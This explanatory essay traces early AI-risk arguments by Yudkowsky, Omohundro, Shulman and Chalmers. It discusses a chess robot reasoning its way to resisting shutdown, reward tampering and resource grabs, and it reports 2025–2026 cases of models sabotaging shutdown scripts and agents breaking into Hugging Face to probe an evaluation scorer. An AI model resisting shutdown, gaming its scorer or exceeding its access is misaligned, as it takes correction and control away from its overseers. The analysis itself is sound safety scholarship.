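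Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted intelligent machines to love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would find human happiness rewarding.

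Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. If so, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He had used this image in 2004, but in the 2008 chapter he explained why testing might not reveal the problem. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things people like, so its makers think it works. Once it is powerful enough to make the tiny faces, they become an easier way to get smiles.

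He supported this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. They had kept back another 100 photographs, and the network classified all of those correctly too. But when the Pentagon tested the network, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

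Yudkowsky wrote in a note that the story could be apocryphal and that he had not found a first-hand report. It is therefore no evidence of how often such failures happen, but the reasoning holds even if the story is false. The rules "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" give the same answers for all 200 photographs, so the network could not learn from them which rule its makers wanted. The 100 photographs the makers had kept back did not help, because they were taken on the same days.

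Hibbard saw a draft and wrote a reply. He dates it to June 2006 in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page that lists his writings. By Yudkowsky's account, Hibbard argued that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a machine learns from rewards. He also said that he had replaced his proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and the happiness it recognised would train its behaviour.

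This improves on the tank network, which stopped learning before anyone used it. Hibbard's machine could learn from people's objections that a smiley face is not a happy person. But the correction works only while the machine depends on honest signals from people. Yudkowsky warned against any design in which the programmers hold a "reward button" that a smarter AI could take from them, and an AI that can fake smiles could probably fake people's agreement too.

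A superintelligence would know the difference between a picture and a person, but like Bostrom's paperclip machine it could know this without caring.

Hibbard later moved closer to his critics. In a May 2012 paper, he proposed defining a machine's goals by its model of the world, so that the machine would gain nothing by deceiving itself. That September he wrote a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", about the column in which his first proposal had appeared. In December he became a research associate of Yudkowsky's institute.

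### The atomic pile

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago to make the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Whether the reaction would sustain itself depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The team finished layer 57 on 1 December 1942, and the next afternoon they slowly withdrew the last control rod until the reaction kept itself going.

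Yudkowsky used the example of the atomic pile to answer people who thought AI could not improve suddenly because AI research had always been slow. Physicists had taken years to build the pile, but the reactions in it ran at the speed of neutrons. Similarly, slow research by people might produce a machine that improves at the speed of transistors.

He also compared a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average with one that triggers 1.0006. Suppose each improvement triggers k more of the same size. The first leads to k others, those lead to k² more, and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1.

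| k | Total improvements, counting the first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | About 1,667 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half an improvement to the total. Raising it from 0.9994 to 1.0006, a much smaller change, removes any limit on the total. So researchers making steady progress could see little sign of a chain reaction until shortly before it started. This is the best part of the analogy because it shows how gradual change can have an abrupt effect.

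However, growth without limit can still be slow. At k = 1, the total grows by one improvement per round forever. At k = 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. That is about two minutes if a round lasts a tenth of a second, but 96 years if it lasts a month. The analogy therefore depends on either short rounds or a k well above 1.

The analogy also assumes that k does not fall. Fermi's reaction used up very little of its uranium, but an AI may make the easiest improvements first and find the rest harder. Fermi could also calculate k from theory before he added a layer, whereas nobody in 2008 could calculate it for an AI.

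Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but people went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. He also thought that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, which people exaggerate, is tiny on a scale that starts with an amoeba, so a machine might cross it in a month. He considered sharp jumps more likely than not, but refused to give a narrow range of estimates. As in 2001, he also thought that cautious safety plans would assume a jump. Hanson, who debated the question with him in 2008, doubted that one machine could get so far ahead of everybody else.

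### Evidence from 2026

*New report*, the 2013 announcement of a paper by Yudkowsky on this question, still treats whether self-improvement would "die out or blow up" as unresolved. By 2026 AI systems were doing some AI research, so economists could try to estimate the answer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added more researchers or computing power. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Their calculation follows a small gain round a loop:

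1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. An efficiency gain of 1% raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. Progress accelerates by itself only if those 0.065 points add more than 1% to research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so productivity rose about 9% per point, well below 15%. On these figures, a 1% increase in effort leads to a further increase of roughly 0.6%, so k is about 0.6, and an initial gain of 1% eventually grows to about 2.5%.

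The result is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their productivity, which would make the true figure lower. But they also think the return is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate it. They list another estimate in which the efficiency of algorithms grows tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which raises the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and it does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

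The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further progress on the cheaper stage can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" and mention shortages of computing power and data as other possible limits.

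Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defined a number that is even closer to Yudkowsky's k. It is how much an improvement in AI helps further research, divided by how much harder the next improvement has become. In an invented example, one unit of improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, but bottlenecks let only 60% of that benefit through, leaving a 6% gain, while the next unit is 8% harder. The number is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75, and the effect dies out because this is below 1.

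In this model, rapid progress is not evidence that the number is above 1, because more spending can also produce it. The number can also be above 1 for some time before anyone notices. Burtsev found that several laboratories can have a combined number above 1 even when each laboratory's own number is below 1. If an improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, the combined number is 1.1. A whole industry might therefore cross the threshold before the single machine Yudkowsky had pictured.

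The time it takes to build each new system also matters. If the number is 1.2 and each system takes six months to build, the extra progress takes at least about 23 months to double, however many researchers there are.

Figures about how much AI researchers use AI are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing code themselves in 2021 to using agents that edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's AI, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before a preview of its coding tool came out. On his blog, Willison (2026) shows a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

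None of these figures measures k. A laboratory could automate most of its programming and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more AI participation in research does not by itself show that self-improvement is sustained. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which each system must help produce a successor that is better at making the next improvement, and this must continue through a series of systems.

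The evidence suggests there is a feedback loop, which is probably still below the threshold but seems to be getting stronger. This is much more evidence than Yudkowsky had in 2008, but it doesn't yet show the intelligence explosion he expected.

### From thinking to power

Yudkowsky thought people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of professors rather than humans in general. He argued that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun overlook that it took intelligence to invent guns. Humans had no impressive claws or teeth, but they beat lions and wolves by inventing weapons that no other animal could have expected.

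Yudkowsky described three ways to imagine a hostile superintelligence. If it resembles a human genius, it is about as dangerous as one. If it resembles a civilisation from the far future, it will quickly have that civilisation's technology. If it differs from people as people differ from wolves, its methods will seem like magic to us, just as a wolf cannot understand how a gun works. He thought this last comparison, between species, was the closest, although it tells us the least about what would happen.

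A mind in a computer would still need a way to act. Yudkowsky argued that nothing in physics prevents a brain from running a million times faster than ours, which would give it a year of thought every 31 seconds. Human hands would be intolerably slow for such a mind, so it would look for the shortest route to faster tools. It could get people to make a few simple things, use those to make better ones, and eventually build nanotechnology that needed no human help. He guessed that this might take a week, and stressed that it was only a scenario he had thought of.

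Yudkowsky warned that each added detail makes a story less likely. A plan with six steps, each with an 80% chance of working, has about a 26% chance of working overall. He answered that a mind can choose another route if one is blocked. With five such plans, the chance that at least one works is about 78%, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If they all rely on nanotechnology, and nanotechnology is much harder than he thought, they would all fail. Fast thinking also cannot replace slow experiments, which is a problem for Vinge's story of the prisoner too.

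The remaining question is why the AI would use this power against people. Yudkowsky wrote that it would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This famous line describes indifference very well, but it doesn't show that AIs with many different goals would all want more atoms. Without an argument for that, concluding that an AI would take people apart because it could is an example of the giant cheesecake fallacy, which Yudkowsky himself described. Omohundro was working on the missing argument around the time the book came out.

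### One team, a majority or everybody

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one capable group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy fails if anybody refuses. He thought raising $100 million was far easier than changing world politics, so he preferred local strategies where they could work. Whether a local strategy could work depends on what a single AI can do.

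| If... | Then... |
|---|---|
| Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | It is enough for most AIs to be Friendly, and laws and shared research can help |
| The first AI past some threshold can stop all the others | One team has to succeed, but it must do so before anybody else and on its first attempt |
| One hostile AI can destroy humanity, and no Friendly AI can prevent people from building it | Everybody has to succeed or refrain, for ever |

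Yudkowsky compared the last case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs appears. If each new AI had a 2% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one of a hundred would be hostile is about 87%. He thought this case unlikely and planned for the one in which the first AI decides the outcome.

The case for that choice depends on the jump happening. If k stays below 1, or rises slowly across a whole industry, a single AI may never gain such a lead, and laws become much more useful.

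Yudkowsky expected little from restrictions. Giving up a technology usually requires everybody's agreement, and "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but computers are everywhere, so he thought people lacked only the knowledge to build a dangerous AI. His view of control now seems too pessimistic. The leading AI systems depend on data centres, which people can see and object to. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A delay of some years might matter a great deal, even if, as Yudkowsky could answer, the same computing power will be cheap one day.

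Yudkowsky also doubted Vinge's hope of making people superhuman first. He compared upgrading a human brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, and thought it would be easier to build the aircraft. Brains did not evolve to be modified, he argued, and a person with a greatly altered mind might go mad.

### The chapter's premises

| Premise | Mark in the 2008 chapter |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: brains run far below the speed that physics allows |
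| Explosion | Argued for: the atomic pile and human evolution show how steady causes can produce jumps |
| Power | Argued for: intelligence gave people their weapons, and a fast mind could build its own tools |
| Goal independence | Argued for: possible minds vary enormously, and human motives come from evolution |
| Convergent subgoals | Argued for as regards keeping a goal; otherwise asserted, in the line about atoms |
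| Value specification | Argued for: programmers can choose the wrong goal or write code that pursues a different one |
| Containment | Asserted: nobody could modify a superhuman AI without its consent |
| Competition | Argued for briefly: computers are everywhere, and giving up AI would require everybody's agreement |

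## Omohundro's basic AI drives, 2007–2012

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the argument missing from Yudkowsky's line about atoms. He tried to show why machines with almost any goal would protect themselves, keep their goals and gather resources. This is the convergent-subgoals premise, which Bostrom restated in 2012.

Omohundro presented his argument to about 1,000 people in September 2007, at a conference of the Singularity Institute, which he advised. The talk appears in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), alongside the abstract of a longer paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. A second paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), appeared in the proceedings of a Memphis conference in early 2008.

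Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build programs that improve themselves. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he spoke at length about how badly people write software. He cited an overflow error that destroyed a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket 40 seconds after launch, and an estimate that the average programmer produced about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that machines should write software instead, and then asked how machines that could rewrite themselves would behave.

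### Why a machine would rewrite itself

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether engineers built the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

For such a system, improving its own program is unusually valuable because it makes every later action more effective. Suppose a chess robot wins 60% of its games and has time for 1,000 more, which gives 600 expected wins. If it gives up 50 games to study its own program and raises its win rate to 70%, its expected wins from the remaining 950 are 665. With time for only 100 games, the same study would reduce its expected wins from 60 to 35, so the incentive is strongest for a machine that will operate for a long time.

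The machine's owners might try to stop it from changing itself by hiding its code or giving it a revulsion at such changes. Omohundro thought a capable machine would treat either barrier as a problem to solve. It might build a second machine with the better design, or hire somebody to do what it could not. This is a good reply if the machine dislikes only editing its own code. It is weaker if its goal also gives it a reason to avoid having a more capable successor, since it would then have no reason to look for a way around the barrier.

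Rewriting is also risky, because a small mistake could change the machine's goal. Programmers often leave a goal implicit in an algorithm. A machine that expects to rewrite itself many times therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is and store it explicitly, so that later versions can check their changes against it.

### Memphis, New York, Chicago

Omohundro then argued that self-improving machines would come to maximise expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome.

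His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his Memphis lecture, is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose each journey costs $100, and she will always pay that to reach a city she prefers. Starting in New York, she goes to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, and has spent $300 to end up where she started. No utility function can describe her preferences, because it would have to assign a higher number to Memphis than to New York, to New York than to Chicago, and to Chicago than to Memphis.

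Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. A gambler who thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the horse wins, and another $60 for one worth $100 if it loses. He pays $120 and collects $100 whether the horse wins or loses.

John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and later economists had proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms must behave as if maximising expected utility. Omohundro saw that this would not persuade anybody about AI, because a machine that grew out of a complicated program might not obey the axioms. He therefore restated the result in terms of what an agent can lose by behaving otherwise. Such an agent can lose resources without gaining anything by its own standards, and a machine able to change itself has an incentive to remove this weakness.

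Evolution removes such weaknesses too, but only when they matter in practice. Omohundro remembered a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny cars, so natural selection had not removed this weakness. A self-improving machine could look for such weaknesses before it met the situations that exposed them.

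The pressure towards consistency has limits. Finding every inconsistency takes time and computing power, and Omohundro accepted that a machine would remove them only if this did not take too many resources. The traveller could also stop going in circles by giving up any one of her three preferences, so consistency alone does not determine where she should live.

A more serious difficulty is that consistent preferences can be about anything. If the traveller enjoys touring the three cities, she has spent $300 on something she likes and nobody has exploited her. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* explains that a person can base utilities on any property of a possible future and still satisfy the axioms. A robot that lets its owner switch it off might therefore be maximising a utility function that assigns the highest utility to futures in which it obeys. The theorem alone does not show that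 a consistent machine will prefer to win games or own computers.

Bushnaq, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to a similar worry that the theory rules nothing out. He accepts that a utility function can technically describe even a rock, but says the function would have to be ludicrously large. The less coherently something behaves, the longer the function that describes it, so the theory remains useful for deciding which systems to treat as decision-makers.

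This reply works for rocks but not for the obedient robot, because "obey your owner" is a short and coherent goal. Omohundro's argument therefore also needs the premise that the machine's goals concern results in the world. That is plausible because people mostly build machines to get results, but the premise would still have to be true of the goals the machine acquires in training.

### Protecting the goal

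Like Yudkowsky and Bostrom before him, Omohundro argued that a machine has reason to keep its goal. In his example, an agent that loves books resists an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them. But he described three kinds of exception.

One exception is a utility function that refers to itself. Omohundro's example is a machine whose goal is to have its stored utility function equal zero for as long as possible, so its best action is to overwrite that function. Another exception is a machine with so little memory that storing its full utility function is a burden. It might delete the parts about situations it never expects to meet. Omohundro thought both cases unlikely in practice.

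The remaining exception, which he credited to the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman, is that a machine may benefit from changing its goals if other agents can see the change. Suppose a thief can gain 10 by stealing something worth 30 to a robot. If the robot fights back, it loses another 15 and the thief loses 40. The thief knows the robot will not fight back, since that would only raise its loss from 30 to 45. The robot then gives itself a new goal that makes punishing a thief worth 20 to it, and shows the thief the change. After a theft, fighting back would now leave the robot at −25 instead of −30, so its threat is credible. The thief would end up 30 worse off, so he decides not to steal, and the robot is better off even by its original goal.

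In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that a very poor machine might accept payment to promote a company's products, and that a defeated military machine might accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extended the exception to bargains, promises and resistance to blackmail. All these cases require somebody else who can help or harm the machine. A machine that nobody can harm has much less reason to compromise, so the exception is least likely to help people with the most dangerous machines.

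Omohundro also considered whether a machine might tamper with its own measure of success. A chess robot could keep its number of wins in a register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and just keep increasing the number, much as a rat with a wire in its brain's pleasure centre presses a lever instead of eating. A robot whose goal is to win actual games has no reason to do this, and has a reason to protect the register from false entries. Omohundro treated this as a matter of stating the goal correctly, which may be harder than he suggested.

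### The chess robot's off switch

Omohundro (2008) began the published paper by asking, "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" He answered that without special precautions such a robot would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off.

Suppose the robot wants only to win as many games as possible and expects 1,000 more wins if it keeps running. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off for good before it plays again. It can make this impossible, but the effort will cost it 5 wins. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins, and if it resists, it can expect 995. It gains 95 wins by resisting, without any fear of death. Changing one thing at a time shows what the result depends on:

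| What changes | Expected score if it does nothing | Expected score if it resists | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 995 | 95 |
| It expects only 40 more wins | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Resisting costs 120 wins | 900 | 880 | −20 |
| The chance of a shutdown is 0.4% | 996 | 995 | −1 |
| It values wins by any robot, and an equally good one would replace it | 1,000 | 995 | −5 |
| Its goal deducts 200 points for resisting | 900 | 795 | −105 |

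With the original goal, a robot gains by resisting whenever the chance of a shutdown multiplied by its expected wins is greater than the number of wins it would lose by resisting. If the chance of a shutdown is 10% and it would lose 5 wins by resisting, then resisting is worthwhile only if it expects more than 50 wins. Long-lived machines with open-ended goals have the strongest reason to resist, and a machine with a small task that is nearly finished may have none.

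Changing the goal can also remove the incentive to resist, depending on the details. A 200-point penalty for resisting is enough if the robot expects 1,000 more wins. If it expects 10,000, resisting gains 995 points before the penalty and 795 after it. A robot that values good chess no matter who plays it may still prefer to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of its replacement's. Some goals directly oppose the drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible.

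None of this contradicts Omohundro, who defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He thought the basic point was simple. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to argue with him.

People objected partly because ordinary chess programs don't behave this way. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. That is true of a program that considers only moves on a board, because it cannot compare a future in which somebody unplugs it with one in which nobody does. The calculation above requires a machine that can predict what its owner will do and how that affects its games. Omohundro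 usually specified that he meant sufficiently powerful systems, but he invited the objection by joking in his 2007 talk about a programmer whose chess program tries to save itself.

### Why chess leads to bank robbery

Omohundro observed that everything a machine does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He described rational machines as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". More resources nearly always allow more utility, so machines with almost any goal have reason to acquire more. The chess robot could use extra computers to search for better moves, and money for chess books and tutoring. If its goal includes nothing about other people's property, the robot has no reason in principle not to hack the computers or rob a bank.

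A machine can also do more with the resources it already has. If another gigabyte of memory would win the chess robot three more games when used for openings but only one more when used for endgames, the robot should move memory from endgames to openings until the two gains are equal. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle and also applied it to the sizes of the heart and lungs and to the departments of a company. He thought the drives towards efficiency and creativity could do people a great deal of good. He was more worried about the drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources, which could make a machine behave like a paranoid sociopath obsessed with chess.

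However, robbing a bank would usually be a poor way for the robot to pay for chess lessons, because the police may catch it and its owner will probably switch it off. Omohundro's argument gives the robot a reason to want the money, but whether it should steal depends on its other options.

### When fighting is a bad bet

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Shulman considered machines that have a real chance of defeating humanity but cannot be confident of success. He argued that the drives are less threatening in such machines than in an overwhelmingly powerful one, because an attack is less likely to succeed and the machine has more reason to cooperate.

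The machine has to compare what it gets by cooperating with what it can expect from fighting, including the chance of defeat. In an invented example, winning would give a machine 100 units of resources, and losing would leave it with nothing. One machine values every unit equally, while another needs only 20 units to satisfy its goal completely and places no value on the other 80.

| Machine | What people give it for cooperating | Chance of victory above which it should fight |
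|---|---|---|
| Values every unit equally | 10 | 10% |
| Values every unit equally | 30 | 30% |
| Needs only 20 units | 10 | 50% |
| Needs only 20 units | 19 | 95% |

Shulman proposed that, if people cannot make AIs robustly safe, they might still reduce the risk by building machines whose demands take few resources to meet and by credibly promising to make cooperation worthwhile. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that refusing to satisfy an AI's unintended but easily met preferences can needlessly turn a cooperative situation into a hostile one.

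These proposals work best while people can still defend themselves. If the machine is certain to win, it will fight for even the last unit of resources, unless its goal gives that unit no value. Even a limited goal may leave some use for more resources, as in Bostrom's example of the machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The machine also has to believe that people will keep their promise after it has given up its chance to fight. Still, Shulman's argument shows that wanting resources does not by itself lead to catastrophe, because the machine must also expect to do better by taking them than by working for them.

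### A factory and a meadow

Omohundro's argument about resources was mostly informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned it into a mathematical model that divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total.

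An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility is the same whatever happens there, but it may still have reason to use the region's resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values only the paperclips in its factory and is indifferent to a meadow where people live. It has 10 units of energy, and each unit makes 5 paperclips. If it ignores the meadow, it can make 50 paperclips. If it first uses 4 units to cover the meadow with solar panels, the panels will replace those 4 units and supply 6 more. It will then have 16 units and can make 80 paperclips.

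Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan of this kind a "cheap lunch": it may need resources for a time, but it returns them and produces extra. They prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to never reduces the agent's utility, provided that the rest of its plan does not need the borrowed resources. The agent can always leave the extra resources unused, and it gains if they let it do something better elsewhere.

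They predict from the model that agents will trade with others only as long as trade gains them more than force would. This is their answer to Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that intelligent machines would behave ethically because cooperation is useful. They also predict that a powerful agent will leave people alone only if it values the state of the region where they live, and perhaps not even then. The agent can take the resources in that region as well as those elsewhere, which counters Frank Tipler's suggestion that machines would ignore humanity because resources are so abundant.

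The model makes an important simplification by assuming that each region responds predictably to the agent's actions, so the people in the meadow can never surprise it. If they break the panels and start a fight in which the agent loses 12 units, it has lost more than it gained, and the meadow is no longer a cheap lunch. The proof therefore applies to an agent that can take resources without a lasting loss, but it doesn't show whether a particular machine could do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems are not difficult and confirm Omohundro's intuitions only as far as simple models apply to reality. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such formal results establish.

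*AI prediction case study 5*, a post about a conference paper on famous predictions, distinguishes a weak version of Omohundro's claim, that AIs could have these drives, from a strong version, that they very likely would. The chess robot and the formal model support the weak version well. The strong version also depends on which goals people give to machines, how far ahead the machines plan, and what resistance they expect.

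### Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers could look for such behaviour in real systems. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, found that some language models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of problems. OpenAI's model o3 did this much less often when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

This resembles the case of the chess robot, since a model that is off solves no problems. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so some of the behaviour may be imitation. The models may also have given priority to the instruction to finish the problems. The effect of clearer instructions supports Omohundro's view that people can counteract a drive, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably.

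In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Omohundro had predicted that machines would break into other people's computers to get things that would help with their goals, which can include information about a scorer. The finding is much weaker evidence for a drive to survive or accumulate resources, because the agents' apparent aim was tied to the evaluation.

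### Scaffolding

Omohundro's fullest proposals for counteracting the drives are in his 2012 chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*. He began with a method he expected to fail, forbidding bad actions one at a time. If the chess robot robs people at cash machines, its designers could give it a strong aversion to going within ten feet of a cash machine. Its goals still require money, so it would rob people from ten feet away. If the designers then forbid it to take things by force, it may hire somebody else to do so.

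He preferred to start with deliberately limited machines. Such a machine might run only on certain hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed amount of energy. Engineers would prove mathematically that it was very unlikely to break these limits, and it would switch itself off if anything unexpected happened. He also wanted the machine's goals to agree with its limits, because otherwise it would search for differences between the real hardware and the engineers' model of it. People could then use these machines to help design safer and more powerful ones. He named this the "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy, after the temporary supports that hold up a stone structure until it can stand by itself.

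A fixed lifetime and budget are sensible choices, because they reduce what a machine can gain by resisting shutdown. A chess robot that has time for only 40 more wins has little reason to resist being switched off. But Omohundro admitted that these limits would also make the machine less powerful and unable to respond creatively to surprises, so its owners would be under pressure to relax them. He did not say how to stop a less careful company from leaving out the scaffolding.

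For the longer term, Omohundro wanted machines to have cooperative goals and to live under laws that other machines would help enforce. He compared this with the way human societies usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. The plan requires machines powerful enough and willing to restrain a dangerous one, so it would fail if a single hostile machine became stronger than all the others together.

### Omohundro's premises

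Omohundro quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, but the drives do not depend on it. A machine could improve itself slowly, or not at all, and still have reason to keep itself running. The argument also does not require a single machine to dominate the world, since many machines of similar strength could have the same drives and compete for the same resources.

| Premise | 2007–2008 talks and papers | 2012 chapter |
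|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for briefly: computers may match the brain's power by about 2030 | Argued for briefly, from the same hardware trend |
| Explosion | Absent from the main argument | Absent |
| Power | Asserted: a powerful machine could overcome the barriers its owners set | Asserted: people will not be able to control more powerful systems directly |
| Goal independence | Asserted: designers can give a machine whatever preferences they like | Asserted: a rational machine can care only about chess |
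| Convergent subgoals | Argued for | Argued for |
| Value specification | Asserted: as with a genie, people may get what they asked for and not what they wanted | Argued for: each prohibition leaves a way round, and philosophers still disagree about values |
| Containment | Argued for briefly: a machine will treat any barrier as a problem to solve | Denied for limited early machines; asserted for more powerful ones |
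| Competition | Absent: he discussed how to design the machines, not whether people could stop building them | Absent |

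## Chalmers, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom set out the premises, 2010–2012

By 2009 all eight premises had been published, but they were scattered across web pages, conference talks and a few books, and academic philosophers had mostly ignored them. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, thought this was a shame. After the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit invited him to speak, he rewrote Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The Singularity Institute published several short statements of its case between 2010 and 2012, and in 2012 Bostrom named and defended the two premises about a superintelligence's goals.

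### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, defined three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
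2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument, including the conclusion, has the condition "absent defeaters". He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which makes his claim much more cautious than Vinge's forecast of thirty years. He thought software limited AI more than hardware did, so he distrusted forecasts based on faster chips. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040 but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

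A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision by people or machines to stop. If people lack the ability to build AI, that does not count as a defeater, and the first premise is false. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

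Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were decisions to stop. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers gave two main arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain seems to be a machine, and that people will eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, ought to produce it much faster.

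The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the article, devoted a symposium to it in 2012. In *The singularity: A reply to commentators*, Chalmers (2012) acknowledged 26 contributions. One of these, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, identified a gap in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everybody who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how much luck it needed. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to evolve an AI on a computer. It matters less for copying a brain, since the copy would work however lucky the original was.

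The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children, the usual way to create human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because, as he noted, better sex does not lead to more intelligent children. Copying brains is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and he expected AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one.

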